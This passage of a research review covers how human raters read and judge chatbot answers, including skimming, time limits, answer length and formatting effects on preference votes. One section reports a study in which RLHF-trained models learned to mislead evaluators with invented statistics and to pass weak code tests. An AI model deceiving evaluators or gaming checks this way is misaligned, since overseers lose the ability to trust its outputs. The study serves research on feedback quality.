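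The researchers counted a word as read if the cursor rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. Word coverage, the share of words that met this threshold, averaged 55% for the answers and 59% for the prompts.

The researchers expected coverage well below 100% even from careful people, because readers pass over words like "a" and "the" very quickly. These figures therefore don't mean that participants ignored nearly half the text. A rough correction is to assume that participants read the prompts in full and divide the 55% coverage of answers by the 59% coverage of prompts. This gives 93%, which would leave about 7% of the answers unread. The 7% is probably too low, because some prompts include earlier chatbot replies that participants could also skim.

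Participants skipped an average of 21.71 words in the answer they rejected and 15.63 in the one they chose, or about 16% and 11% of an average 136-word answer. The paper does not define skipped words separately, but they must be only some of the words not covered, since 55% coverage would leave out about 61 words in an answer of that length.

The position of the skipped words is better evidence of skimming than their number. Participants rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in rejected answers. Short, predictable words occur throughout a text, so skipping them wouldn't produce this pattern. Some participants evidently made up their minds before they reached the end.

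Headings could matter to such a rater because they describe text the rater hasn't read. Someone who stops halfway through the plain version of the bread answer won't learn that it also covers freezing. In the formatted version, they can see the heading "To keep it longer" at a glance. A rater who preferred the formatted version would be relying partly on real information about its content, but still wouldn't know whether the advice was right. PreferRead did not test this.

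### Stopping early and going back

The researchers suspect that people often recognize the weaker answer early and stop reading it. But an answer could also lose because the rater read less of it and missed its best points. Recordings of people reading as they please can't show whether the judgment or the partial reading came first.

Some of the difference in coverage may have arisen after the decision. In 54% of trials, participants returned to a part of the text they had already left. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of cases, compared with 25.4% for the rejected answer and 26.1% for the prompt. Among participants who reread anything, 74% visited their chosen answer last, which looks like a final check. The software added up all the time a participant spent on each word, so a second visit could add words the participant had skipped the first time. A participant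 who had already decided could therefore raise the chosen answer's coverage just by rereading it to confirm the choice.

The researchers found that average coverage was 58% among pairs of participants who agreed about an item and 57% among pairs who disagreed, a difference well within chance. They concluded that skipping text does not necessarily make labels worse.

That conclusion is reasonable, but raters can agree and still be wrong. In the worked model above, two hurried raters agreed more often than two patient ones because both relied on the same cue. Low coverage can also have different causes. A rater may read little because one answer is obviously bad, which should increase agreement, or because the rater is careless, which should reduce it unless careless raters share a cue. These effects could cancel out and leave no difference in coverage. To find out whether skimming led to worse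 choices, the researchers would have needed items with a known better answer.

Other results fit the idea that hard pairs take more work. Participants who disagreed read more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315) and were more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, though rereading in general was more common among those who agreed. Overall, two participants chose the same answer only 59% of the time, so many of these pairs were probably hard to decide.

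PreferRead provides almost no evidence about layout. After each choice, participants selected one of five reasons: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other. No option mentioned organization or formatting, and the published analysis does not examine format features. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether people with low coverage more often chose answers with lists, though such a correlation could arise because the lists caused the skimming.

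### Eye tracking in a laboratory

An eye tracker can record reading without blurring the text. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they judged pairs of answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had rated. The participants read one answer at a time, rated each, and then chose between the two. Each participant judged answers to 30 prompts and could skip 15 more on subjects they didn't know well.

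The answers averaged 58 words, yet participants' eyes never rested on about 51% of the words. Well-educated people whose eyes were being tracked in a laboratory are unlikely to have ignored half of such short texts. Skilled readers can take in many words without looking directly at them, and the software may have assigned some glances to a neighbouring word. The cursor and eye-tracking measures are not identical, but the comparison suggests that PreferRead's 55% coverage may be close to ordinary reading. The concentration of skipped words near the end is still the stronger evidence that people stopped early.

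The laboratory study by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that participants spent slightly more reading time per word on rejected answers than on chosen ones. The "chosen" and "rejected" labels came from the original dataset, not the participants' own choices, so the result describes how people read answers that others had disliked. It need not conflict with PreferRead, where people skipped more of the answers they rejected themselves.

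Length may also explain part of the difference in reading time. The chosen answers were considerably longer, and people may spend less time on each word of a longer text. The chosen answers also had slightly longer words, but these normally take more time to read, so word length alone would have had the opposite effect. The study was not designed to separate these influences, and the differences in reading time were small, at around a fifth of a standard deviation.

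The participants often disagreed with each other. Three people judged each of 326 pairs, and all three agreed on 107, about a third. Choosing at random, they would have agreed on about a quarter. The team had selected the two most contrasting answers to each prompt, so careful readers could disagree even when the answers differed greatly in rated quality.

### Crowdworkers at their own computers

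Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, studied people in more ordinary surroundings. Workers from Mechanical Turk used their own computers, picked topics from Wikipedia that interested them, and asked chatbots at least three questions about each. They either scored one answer at a time or compared two side by side. Software estimated their gaze from a webcam and logged gaze and cursor positions about ten times a second. The dataset, IFLLM, has 1,336 records from 59 workers, including 695 comparisons.

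On average, the workers gave most attention to the early part of medium and long answers. They reached the end of short answers quickly and often went back over them. Individual workers differed widely. Some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and turned back, and some barely read the answer.

The screen layout also affected where people looked. In side-by-side comparisons, workers read the left answer faster than the right one. They focused on the opening words of the right answer, but slightly further into the left one, around the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Randomly swapping the two sides, as the PreferRead team did, prevents these differences from favouring one kind of answer overall.

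Reading behaviour helped predict the workers' choices. Reward models that saw only the question and the answers predicted about 55% of the choices correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no special training for the task, managed 53%. A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, reached 64% when it also used mouse and gaze measurements. One useful measurement was how far the worker read into an answer, and workers who read further into the right-hand answer were more likely to prefer it.

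Chang and colleagues suggest that this happens because people tend to finish answers they like. Their explanation matches the PreferRead result and has the same ambiguity, since people may also come to like an answer because they read more of it.

### A random instruction to use bullet points

IFLLM is the only one of the three datasets with random variation in layout. Chang and colleagues randomly told the chatbots to reply in bullet points to test whether the structure of an answer changes how people look at it. They later tried including the presence of this instruction as a feature in their random forest predictor. They dropped it, along with the identity of the chatbot and of the most active workers, because the model either did not use these features or made worse predictions with them.

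This null result is weak evidence against a format preference, partly because the feature records whether a chatbot was told to use bullet points, not whether workers saw them. Chatbots often use bullet points without being told to, and may not use them when told. The paper also doesn't report how often the chatbots received the instruction, or whether it could apply to just one answer in a pair. If both answers had bullets, a worker who liked bullets would have no reason to prefer either on that basis.

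The small number of comparisons is another limitation. If a coin toss had decided separately for each answer whether the chatbot received the instruction, about 348 of the 695 pairs would have exactly one answer written with it. If workers chose that answer 55% of the time, it would win about 191 times, compared with 174 if the instruction had no effect on their choices. A difference of that size could fairly easily arise by chance. Across all 695 pairs, a predictor that knew only about the instruction would be right 52.5% of the time, a small advantage to detect when the random forest's accuracy was uncertain by about one percentage point.

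A strong preference would be easier to detect. If workers chose the bulleted answer 65.5% of the time, the rate in Bharadwaj and colleagues' training set, the same simple predictor would be right nearly 58% of the time, more often than any of the models given only text. The null result is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one, provided the two answers in each pair differed in layout.

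This analysis could miss even a large effect of bullet points. If bullets led people to read further, and people preferred answers they had read further into, the bullets would have influenced the choice. But the random forest's inputs already included how far each person had read, so adding the instruction to use bullets might not improve its predictions.

A simpler test would directly compare workers' gaze and choices for answers with and without the instruction. The paper's additional analyses break down reading behaviour by answer length, task type and individual worker, but not by bullet points, so the question that led Chang and colleagues to vary the layout remains largely unanswered.

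### What a fast choice means

Gaze and cursor records are rare, but many labelling systems can record how long a task takes. However, raters can label quickly either because they skim or because the comparison is easy.

*ResponseRank*, published in December 2025, presents a training method based on research suggesting that people choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Because some raters are faster than others and longer texts take more time, the method compares response times only within groups of similar tasks. In its test on chatbot answers, each group contained labels from one rater on texts of similar length.

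The method then trains the reward model to give a larger score gap to the pair that the rater judged faster. Suppose a rater makes two choices, and let s₁ be the gap between the chosen and rejected answers in the faster choice and s₂ the gap in the slower one. The model assigns this ordering the probability

P = e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂)/(e^(s₂) + 1)

Training raises this probability. The 1 in each denominator represents a fixed reference point with a gap of zero, which pushes the model to score both chosen answers above the rejected ones. With only one choice in a group, the expression reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula.

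If the faster choice has a gap of 1.7 and the slower one a gap of 0.5, the probability is about 42%. If the gaps are swapped, it falls to about 17%. In both cases the reward model ranks the answers as the rater did, but training favours the first case, where the faster choice reflects the stronger preference.

In simulations, where the researchers made response times depend on preference strength, the method matched standard training with 61% to 83% of the data. But reward models trained with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons labelled by 227 crowdworkers, performed poorly. When the researchers instead measured preference strength by agreement among four raters, accuracy on a separate benchmark was 3 percentage points higher than with standard training. The method evidently failed with real response times because they were a poor measure of preference strength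 in this dataset.

The researchers suggest that the recorded times covered more than the choice itself. MultiPref's raters also judged each pair on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, stated how strong their preference was, and gave reasons. A rater who chose instantly but wrote a long justification would appear slow. The fast labels could also have weakened the signal by mixing clear preferences with careless choices, but the experiment did not test for this.

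How developers should treat fast labels depends on why raters chose quickly. *ResponseRank* would give these labels more influence on the size of the score gap, while *Tracing How Annotators Think* suggests flagging labels that follow abnormally fast reading as possibly low quality. If hurried raters favour lists, a method that treats speed as a sign of conviction would teach the reward model to value lists even more. But discarding fast labels would remove some of the most reliable ones if most fast choices concern obvious differences. PreferRead's own results give some support to this second concern, since slower reading went with more disagreement.

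Reading speed alone also doesn't show what a rater judged. *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) offers some older evidence. In 2023, raters with relevant education scored chatbot answers about climate change from 1 to 5, separately on presentation and content, with three raters for each answer. For GPT-4's answers, two raters differed by an average of 0.62 points on spelling, grammar and punctuation, 0.97 on accuracy and 1.26 on whether the answer was specific enough. Tone was an exception among the presentation measures, at 1.22.

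Surface features that people judge alike would make convenient cues, but agreement doesn't show that people judge those features faster. The study also used paragraphs of three or four sentences, so we can learn little about bullets and headings from its measures of presentation. Surface cues would have misled raters about the content of ChatGPT's answers, which scored best of seven models on style, clarity and linguistic correctness but ranked between fourth and last on the four measures of content.

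### How the recording changes the reading

Each of the three reading studies created conditions that differ from an ordinary labelling job:

| Study | People | Answers | Conditions likely to affect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | 300 online workers | About 136 words, two side by side | Blurred text and a fixed fee |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | 24 graduates in a laboratory | About 58 words, one at a time | A separate rating for each answer |
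| Chang and colleagues | 59 crowdworkers | Varying lengths, one alone or two side by side | A minimum time and removal of some low-reading workers |

On a normal screen, a rater can notice the headings and bold phrases first and use them to decide what to read. PreferRead's blurring interfered with this behaviour, which matters most here, because participants had to move the cursor over a heading to read it. The blur presumably left each answer's length and outline visible, so participants could still have used some layout cues. The study can't show whether they relied on layout more or less than they would have on an ordinary page.

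The cursor also slowed people down. The recorded speeds work out to roughly 180 to 190 words a minute, compared with the 240 assumed for the reading-time table above. In a pilot survey with 68 responses, seven people complained about the slower reading and eight liked the method, some because the small window helped them focus. If each word takes more effort to read, people have more reason to stop early, so the interface may have caused some of the skipping it recorded.

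Chang and colleagues, by contrast, discouraged rushing by requiring workers to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. This was not very demanding, since it left an average of 30 seconds for typing, reading and judging on each of three questions. The team also checked how much of the answers each worker had viewed. Of the 83 workers, 39 fell below its thresholds, and it removed 24 of them after reviewing their written summaries. A company that doesn't record how much workers read would have kept those 24 workers' labels. Removing them was sensible for training a predictor, but the remaining data can't show how common skimming is among crowdworkers.

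Chang and colleagues' instructions also affected the mouse data, because they encouraged workers to move the cursor to whatever they were looking at. Even so, gaze and cursor positions were only weakly related for short answers. They matched much better for longer answers, where workers had to scroll. A company that logged only cursor movements would therefore learn more about how raters read long answers than short ones.

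None of the three teams varied the time available. PreferRead's participants skipped the ends of answers without a deadline, so partial reading does not require a strict limit. Adding a three-minute deadline to the same task might not show whether a limit makes people skip more, because at the recorded speeds an average item takes about two minutes to read in full, which leaves a minute to decide. To compare tight and generous limits, a study would need longer answers or a deadline under three minutes.

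## Experiments on time, length and presentation

Recordings can show that people stop reading early, but to find out whether a deadline or a bulleted list changes their judgment, researchers have to vary it. Several teams have run similar experiments on AI answers, usually changing one thing at a time.

### Three minutes for a long passage

For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues hired 35 people through the freelance site Upwork to judge a language model's answers to questions about long passages. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Each question had two possible answers. The model gave one of them, with an argument for it, and the evaluator had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on screen. In a parallel experiment, 10 students who knew Python had 10 minutes to decide whether a model's program was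 correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 3,750 words. Reading one at 240 words a minute would take more than 15 minutes, so an evaluator could cover about a fifth of it within the three-minute limit. Evaluators used the full three minutes. A correct judgment paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so they had a reason to try.

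The experiment compared answers from the same model before and after RLHF. The team trained the question-answering model once with a reward model built from people's earlier judgments of such arguments, and once with one built from Arena votes. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed two very simple tests. The last column of the table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

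| Task and source of the reward | Share of all judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgments of arguments | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Training hardly improved the answers themselves. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model's output, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible evaluators.

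The 58.5% error rate is worse than chance. Reading too little would make judgments more random and push the error rate towards 50%, so something in the answers must have misled evaluators. The trained model had become better at presenting invented or selectively chosen evidence. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. Checking a quoted figure takes longer than noticing it, much as checking that a section covers its stated topic takes longer than reading the heading.

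The programs complicate this comparison because the incorrect ones looked less organized after training, with fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and a more tangled flow. Evaluators struggled to follow them, so they used a handful of tests as a shortcut and approved programs that passed. Hurried judges evidently don't always reward visible structure.

Everyone worked under the same time limit before and after training, so training caused the rise in errors. No comparison group had more time, so it's unclear whether people given half an hour would have caught most of the invented evidence or hardly any of it. The people who gave the reference answers had no time limit, but they can't serve as that comparison group because they answered the questions directly instead of judging a model's argument.

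Training also produced a misleading model when the labels weren't rushed. One of the two question-answering reward models was trained on judgments from people with no time limit, and that setup had the 58.5% error rate. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for correctness, it misled people far less often. All of these results come from small models, with about 7 billion parameters, and from people judging a single output as right or wrong, whereas a rater choosing between two answers can at least notice when the answers contradict each other.

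### Ten minutes or thirty

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) compared two time limits. Its 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water contamination it had caused. They were given seven documents, including a government brochure and a campaign group's pamphlet, and had either 10 or 30 minutes to read them and write an essay. Some could use a chatbot at the start, some near the end, some throughout and some not at all. In a pilot with no time limit, people took about 20 minutes.

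After the essay, participants saw the documents' titles and rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance. Those without a chatbot got 36.9% of these ratings correct after 10 minutes and 45.3% after 30. For every kind of chatbot access, accuracy was between 5 and 9 percentage points higher after 30 minutes than after 10.

The improvement in source evaluation could simply reflect participants opening more documents rather than judging them better. Participants could say that they hadn't read a document or didn't know, and both responses counted as wrong. With seven documents and three ratings for each, the gain without a chatbot was fewer than two extra correct ratings out of 21, which people could achieve just by opening one more document. Their memory of the documents also improved, from 2.11 to 2.99 points out of seven.

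Interaction logs show that people who began without a chatbot viewed considerably more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes than when they had less time. The extra time made little difference for people who had the chatbot from the start. A longer limit therefore seems to increase reading only when people still need to read to do the task. A vendor that gave its raters more time might see no benefit if the raters were already asking a chatbot for summaries.

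Participants who were short of time had some reason to use a chatbot. With 10 minutes, those who had one from the start averaged 3.80 or 3.49 points on their essays, depending on whether they kept it throughout, while those without one averaged 2.75. With 30 minutes, those without a chatbot did better, averaging 5.76 points compared with 4.51 and 4.71 for the two chatbot groups. None of these pairwise differences was statistically significant, but the overall reversal was.

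The two time groups may not have been fully comparable. Zhi and colleagues say they randomly assigned people to a type of chatbot access, but are less explicit about how people ended up with 10 or 30 minutes, and they paid $4 for the short version and $8 for the long one. Participants also had to write an essay in that time, which raters don't usually do. Nobody chose between two answers, and the layout of the documents stayed the same, so the experiment provides evidence about whether time pressure reduces reading, but not about how much layout influences people's choices.

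### Short, medium and long explanations

Varying the length of an answer might seem like another way to vary time pressure. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 working professionals to check a chatbot's answers to 15 questions from a test of critical thinking. Each answer had step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of the answers, the researchers changed the conclusion to a wrong one but left the reasoning unchanged.

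The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the team sorted them afterwards into short, medium and long thirds. Participants recognized a wrong answer an estimated 25% of the time when it was short, 54% when it was medium and 31% when it was long. They accepted correct answers between 71% and 81% of the time, whatever the length.

The fall from medium to long answers could be because people read long answers less thoroughly. That doesn't explain the short answers well, because people missed most of the errors even though 42 words take only about ten seconds to read. Even the longest answer takes less than 40 seconds to read, much less than the chatbot answers that raters compare.

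Length may not explain the pattern. The team did not write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, so each length group contained different questions. With only seven wrong answers across the three groups, one item with an obvious contradiction could account for much of the peak for medium answers. The statistical model accounted for differences in question difficulty, but it was based on very few questions, and its estimates have wide ranges of 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones.

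Friedman and colleagues point out a further problem, which better-matched questions wouldn't fix. Longer answers took more time and effort to read, so the study can't separate the effect of length from the effects of reading time or tiredness. They suggest limiting reading time or recording how long people look at each answer.

An older paper, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), found a similar rise and fall, with people rating longer answers more highly until repetition became a problem. This is also a correlation across different answers, so it has the same weakness.

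### Lawyers and the longer memo

*JudgmentBench* provides better evidence about length, from 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. They judged work on 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the work, and was told to make each piece excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision, completeness and three other respects. For some tasks the lawyers scored each piece against a rubric, a list of specific points to award or deduct. For others they chose the better of two pieces at a time.

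The researchers then measured how well each method recovered the intended order, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Comparisons averaged 0.908 and rubrics averaged 0.150.

Much of the 0.908 comes from combining many lawyers' judgments. A single comparison favoured the piece intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The low rubric figure may also reflect these particular rubrics, since about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

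Comparing was also much faster, at a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73 for a rubric score. Based on the differences in length that *JudgmentBench* reports, the three pieces for a typical task probably came to around 4,500 words, or 19 minutes of reading at 240 words a minute. The median understates the reading per task, because each lawyer compared the same three pieces in all three pairings and could make the later choices quickly after reading everything at the start. Still, evaluations of both kinds averaged only 4.8 minutes, so three would take about 14 minutes. Many of the lawyers probably skimmed, even though the suggested maximum was 20 minutes per evaluation. *JudgmentBench* suggests that part of the time saved by comparing may come from rules of thumb such as favouring the longer text.

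They tested that idea by reversing the lengths. Twelve of the lawyers came back to judge 300 pairs. The excellent piece in each pair was unchanged, but Claude had written a new, longer version of the weaker one at the same lower quality setting. An excellent piece that had been 400 words longer than the weaker one was now about 400 words shorter. The share of choices in favour of the excellent piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

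The 66% figure comes from a simple calculation on these two numbers. Suppose that being longer adds L percentage points to the excellent piece's chances, being shorter takes away the same amount, and everything else about it adds Q:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting one equation from the other gives L = 13.3, and then Q = 7.0. L is about 66% of the excellent pieces' original 20.3-point advantage over chance. With only twelve lawyers, this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

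This does not measure bias, because longer legal work may cover more edge cases. Asking Claude for more words at the "intermediate" setting may have added useful analysis to the weaker piece, and some lawyers may have switched because it had improved. The calculation counts the effect of any such improvement as an effect of length.

The original comparisons also show that the lawyers didn't simply pick the longer piece. The intended better piece was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so choosing by length alone would have matched the intended order almost every time. The lawyers matched it in 66.9% of comparisons, so they chose the shorter piece about a third of the time. The size of the length difference had little effect on their choices. The intended better piece won 64.0% of comparisons among the quarter of pairs closest in length and 65.7% among the quarter furthest apart.

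The study did not vary formatting, and its instructions to Claude already reflected the layout that senior lawyers expect. But researchers could use a similar reversal to test formatting, by moving the headings and bullets from the better answer to the worse one.

### The same content in two layouts

The effect of formatting should be easier to isolate than the effect of length, because an editor can remove bullets without removing any information. Votes on public sites can't isolate it, because the answers that voters compare also differ in content. This is true of the French votes that *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses.

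Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a small test with matched content. A Gemini model wrote each answer in plain prose and in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headers, bullets and bold text. Soumik and a volunteer each judged the same 30 pairs, in random order with the sides shuffled, and chose the version they would rather read and use. Overall, they chose the formatted version 57% of the time. One chose it in 63% of pairs and the other in exactly half.

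This is very weak evidence in either direction. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no format preference, or with one stronger than the 65.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in unmatched training data. The two people, one of whom had designed the study, agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The paper mentions no time limit. Soumik's main purpose was to check on AI judges, most of which chose markdown far more often on the same pairs.

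A third volunteer chose the first response in all 30 pairs and gave the same confidence rating each time. Soumik left these answers out of the analysis. Because the sides were shuffled, the volunteer picked 14 formatted answers and 16 plain ones. They apparently labelled without reading and showed no preference for either format.

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected far more human judgments. For each of four features, including structure, they recruited 300 people in the US and UK who had passed a screening test for AI work, and asked them to compare two versions of an answer to a query. No one could judge more than three pairs per study, which limited the tiredness and routine that build up over a shift. They paid $1 per submission, equivalent to $15 an hour, which implies about four minutes each. That is a little longer than Google's shortest reported deadlines, and unlike at Google, there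 were no penalties for going over.

The study found that reward models rarely disagreed with the human majority about structure, but this doesn't show how strongly people favour structure. A model and a majority agree when both choose the plain answer as well as when both choose the formatted one. Everyone in the study was also paid at the same rate, so it can't show whether people paid for one minute would have chosen differently from people paid for ten.

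Questions asked before a choice can also affect it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, some participants checked answers for specific problems, including formatting, before giving an overall score, while others gave only the overall score. The first group's overall scores were more closely tied to the problems they had checked for. An experiment that asks people about layout before they choose could therefore create some of the preference it is meant to measure.

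### Time and formatting together

No published experiment appears to have varied both the time available and the formatting of the answers. The central prediction of the time-pressure explanation is that raters give more weight to bullets when they have less time, and whether they do is therefore unknown. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because bullets might help hurried raters find the important content.

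To test whether time pressure makes raters favour bulleted answers, an experiment needs to measure their accuracy separately for errors in bulleted and plain answers. Suppose each pair contains one answer with a planted error, placed equally often in the bulleted answer and the plain one, and raters with plenty of time choose the faulty answer in 20% of pairs regardless of its format. Under a tight limit, they might choose it in 35% of pairs, still regardless of format. Time pressure would then have made them less accurate without increasing their preference for bullets. Alternatively, they might choose it in 50% of pairs when the error is in the bulleted answer and still only 20% when it is in the plain one. The average is 35% in both cases, but only the second set of choices would train a reward model to favour lists.

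An experiment using matched pairs with no errors would be simpler still. Researchers would only need to assign raters to different time limits and count how often they chose the formatted version. If a tight limit raised the share of formatted choices from 50% to 65%, about 170 choices under each limit would give the study an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming the choices are independent. Detecting a rise to 55% with the same probability would take about 1,560 choices under each limit, compared with the 60 choices in Soumik's analysis. With limits of three and ten minutes per choice and pay of $15 an hour, the larger study would cost roughly $5,000 in wages, even if every rater used all the time allowed.

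## Formatting in large collections of human votes

Public comparison sites have collected far more choices than any experiment. A visitor to Arena types a question, reads as much of two anonymous answers as they like, and votes. The visitor is unpaid and has no time limit. If these voters also favour formatted answers, time pressure can't be the reason, although they may still be skimming.

### Preferred and rejected answers

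Zhang and colleagues counted format features in 49,865 Arena votes on answers from more than 70 models:

| | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 192 words | 160 words |
| Contain a list | 38.84% | 31.67% |
| Contain bold text | 7.61% | 4.54% |
| Contain a link | 1.20% | 1.08% |
| Contain an emoji | 0.73% | 0.62% |

These percentages are shares of answers, not win rates. If lists appeared independently in the two answers to a prompt, an answer with a list would have beaten one without about 58% of the time, and the figure for bold would be 63%. The true rates are probably higher, because many prompts call for a list from both models. That leaves fewer pairs where only one answer has a list, and those pairs must account for the whole gap.

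Length could explain much of the gap for lists. Preferred answers were 20% longer and 23% more likely to contain a list, and a longer answer has more room for one. Length is a weaker explanation for bold, which was 68% more common in preferred answers.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that people, unlike GPT-4, don't favour links or emojis. The gaps are only about 60 answers for links and 55 for emojis, out of nearly 50,000. Proportionally, however, the emoji gap is 18%, not far below the gap for lists, so emojis may have been too rare in these votes to show clearly whether people favour them.

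The counts also mix strong and weak models, so bold text could be more common in winning answers only because the strong models used more of it.

### How style control works

Style control tries to deal with that problem. The research group LMSYS, which ran Arena at the time, introduced it in August 2024, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. It starts from the Bradley-Terry formula, but gives one score, β, to each model instead of a score to each answer. It then adds terms for how the two answers differ in style:

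P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values are the differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. A program finds the β and γ values that together best predict the votes, and the adjusted leaderboard ranks models by β alone.

A simplified case shows how the fit can separate a model's strength from its style. Suppose model A beats model B 50% of the time when neither uses a list, and 60% when only A does. Half of A's answers have lists, so A wins 55% of votes overall, and the ordinary formula puts it 0.20 ahead. With a term for lists added, the two models get equal scores and the list term gets a coefficient of 0.41. This works only because A sometimes leaves lists out. If A always used them and B never did, we couldn't tell from the votes between them whether A won because of its lists or its content.

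LMSYS measures each difference relative to the total, as (A's count − B's count)/(A's count + B's count). A 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then rescales the differences so that coefficients for different features are comparable. Each coefficient describes how a model's chances of winning change when its answer is ahead by one standard deviation, a typical amount for that feature.

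In LMSYS's formula, length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. LMSYS called length the dominant factor and the rest "second order". When it left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold to 0.056. Formatted answers tend to be long, so without length in the formula, the formatting coefficients include part of length's association with winning.

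Small coefficients can still change individual models' rankings. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Adjusting for both moved it to 10th and moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th.

### From a coefficient to a probability

Each increase of one standard deviation in a feature multiplies a model's odds of winning by e^γ, where γ is the feature's coefficient. For length, e^0.249 is 1.28, so a model that would otherwise win 50% of votes wins about 56% when its answer is one standard deviation longer, and a 70% win rate rises to about 75%. An increase of one standard deviation in lists raises a 50% win rate to only 50.8%.

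The two bread answers are a more concrete case. Their lengths are almost equal, so length contributes practically nothing. The plain version has no bullets, headers or bold text, so the relative difference for each of these features is 1, as it would be for a single bullet or for fifty. Suppose that one standard deviation is 0.5 for every feature, an invented figure. The formatted answer is then two standard deviations ahead on all three:

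2 × (0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019) = 0.148

σ(0.148) = 53.7%

On the same assumption, an unformatted answer twice as long as the competing answer would win about 54.1% of the time. Formatting would therefore be associated with nearly as large an advantage as doubling the length, even though the two coefficients are very different. If the typical difference in length is smaller, say 0.3, the longer answer's win rate rises to 56.9%.

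These percentages predict votes from associations. They would be the effect of adding bullets only if answers with and without bullets were otherwise alike.

### Newer votes

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emojis and tone to Arena's formula in April 2025. Arena's figures had barely changed by then. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero, and the one for a very positive tone was 0.029, about the same as for headers.

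The newest coefficients on this scale come from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller project from October 2026. Ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant, and people at a language-model conference and online compared the results. The agents then trained their models further, and a second round of voting followed.

| Votes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
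|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, 2024 | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 0.238 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Huang and colleagues, first round | 0.169 | 0.294 | −0.007 | 0.223 |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | 0.394 | 0.222 | 0.117 | −0.007 |

In the first round, lists and bold mattered more than length. Under the earlier assumption about standard deviations, the formatted bread answer would win 73% of the time with the first-round coefficients and 66% with the second-round ones. But the estimates are imprecise because the first fit used only 795 votes and the second 1,096. The 95% interval for bold in the first round runs from 0.030 to 0.445.

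The coefficient for bold then vanished while the one for length more than doubled. People are unlikely to have stopped caring about bold within a few weeks. The four coefficients add up to 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, so the combined association was fairly steady, but the fit divided it differently among features that often appear together.

*What Wins a Vote?* gives a steadier estimate, based on 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, the French government's comparison site. When the analysis included only format features, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more lists with 6.6% higher odds. When it also accounted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure, the increase fell to 11.0% for bold and to 1.7% for lists, which could be chance. The increase for length was 8.3%. An 11.0% increase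 in odds would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%.

Bold is a slightly stronger predictor than length in the French votes, while length is a much stronger predictor than bold on Arena. Measurement may explain part of the contrast, because the French study uses raw differences, so a difference of ten bold phrases counts ten times as much as a difference of one. The models and voters also differ. Lists had the largest formatting coefficient in both of Huang and colleagues' rounds but have no reliable independent association with the French votes.

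### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from a more natural setting. People using the company's chat application occasionally see two answers to their latest message, one from the model they were already using and one from a competing model. They can decline the comparison before either answer appears. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons account for 95.3% of the votes, so a few frequent voters don't dominate the results.

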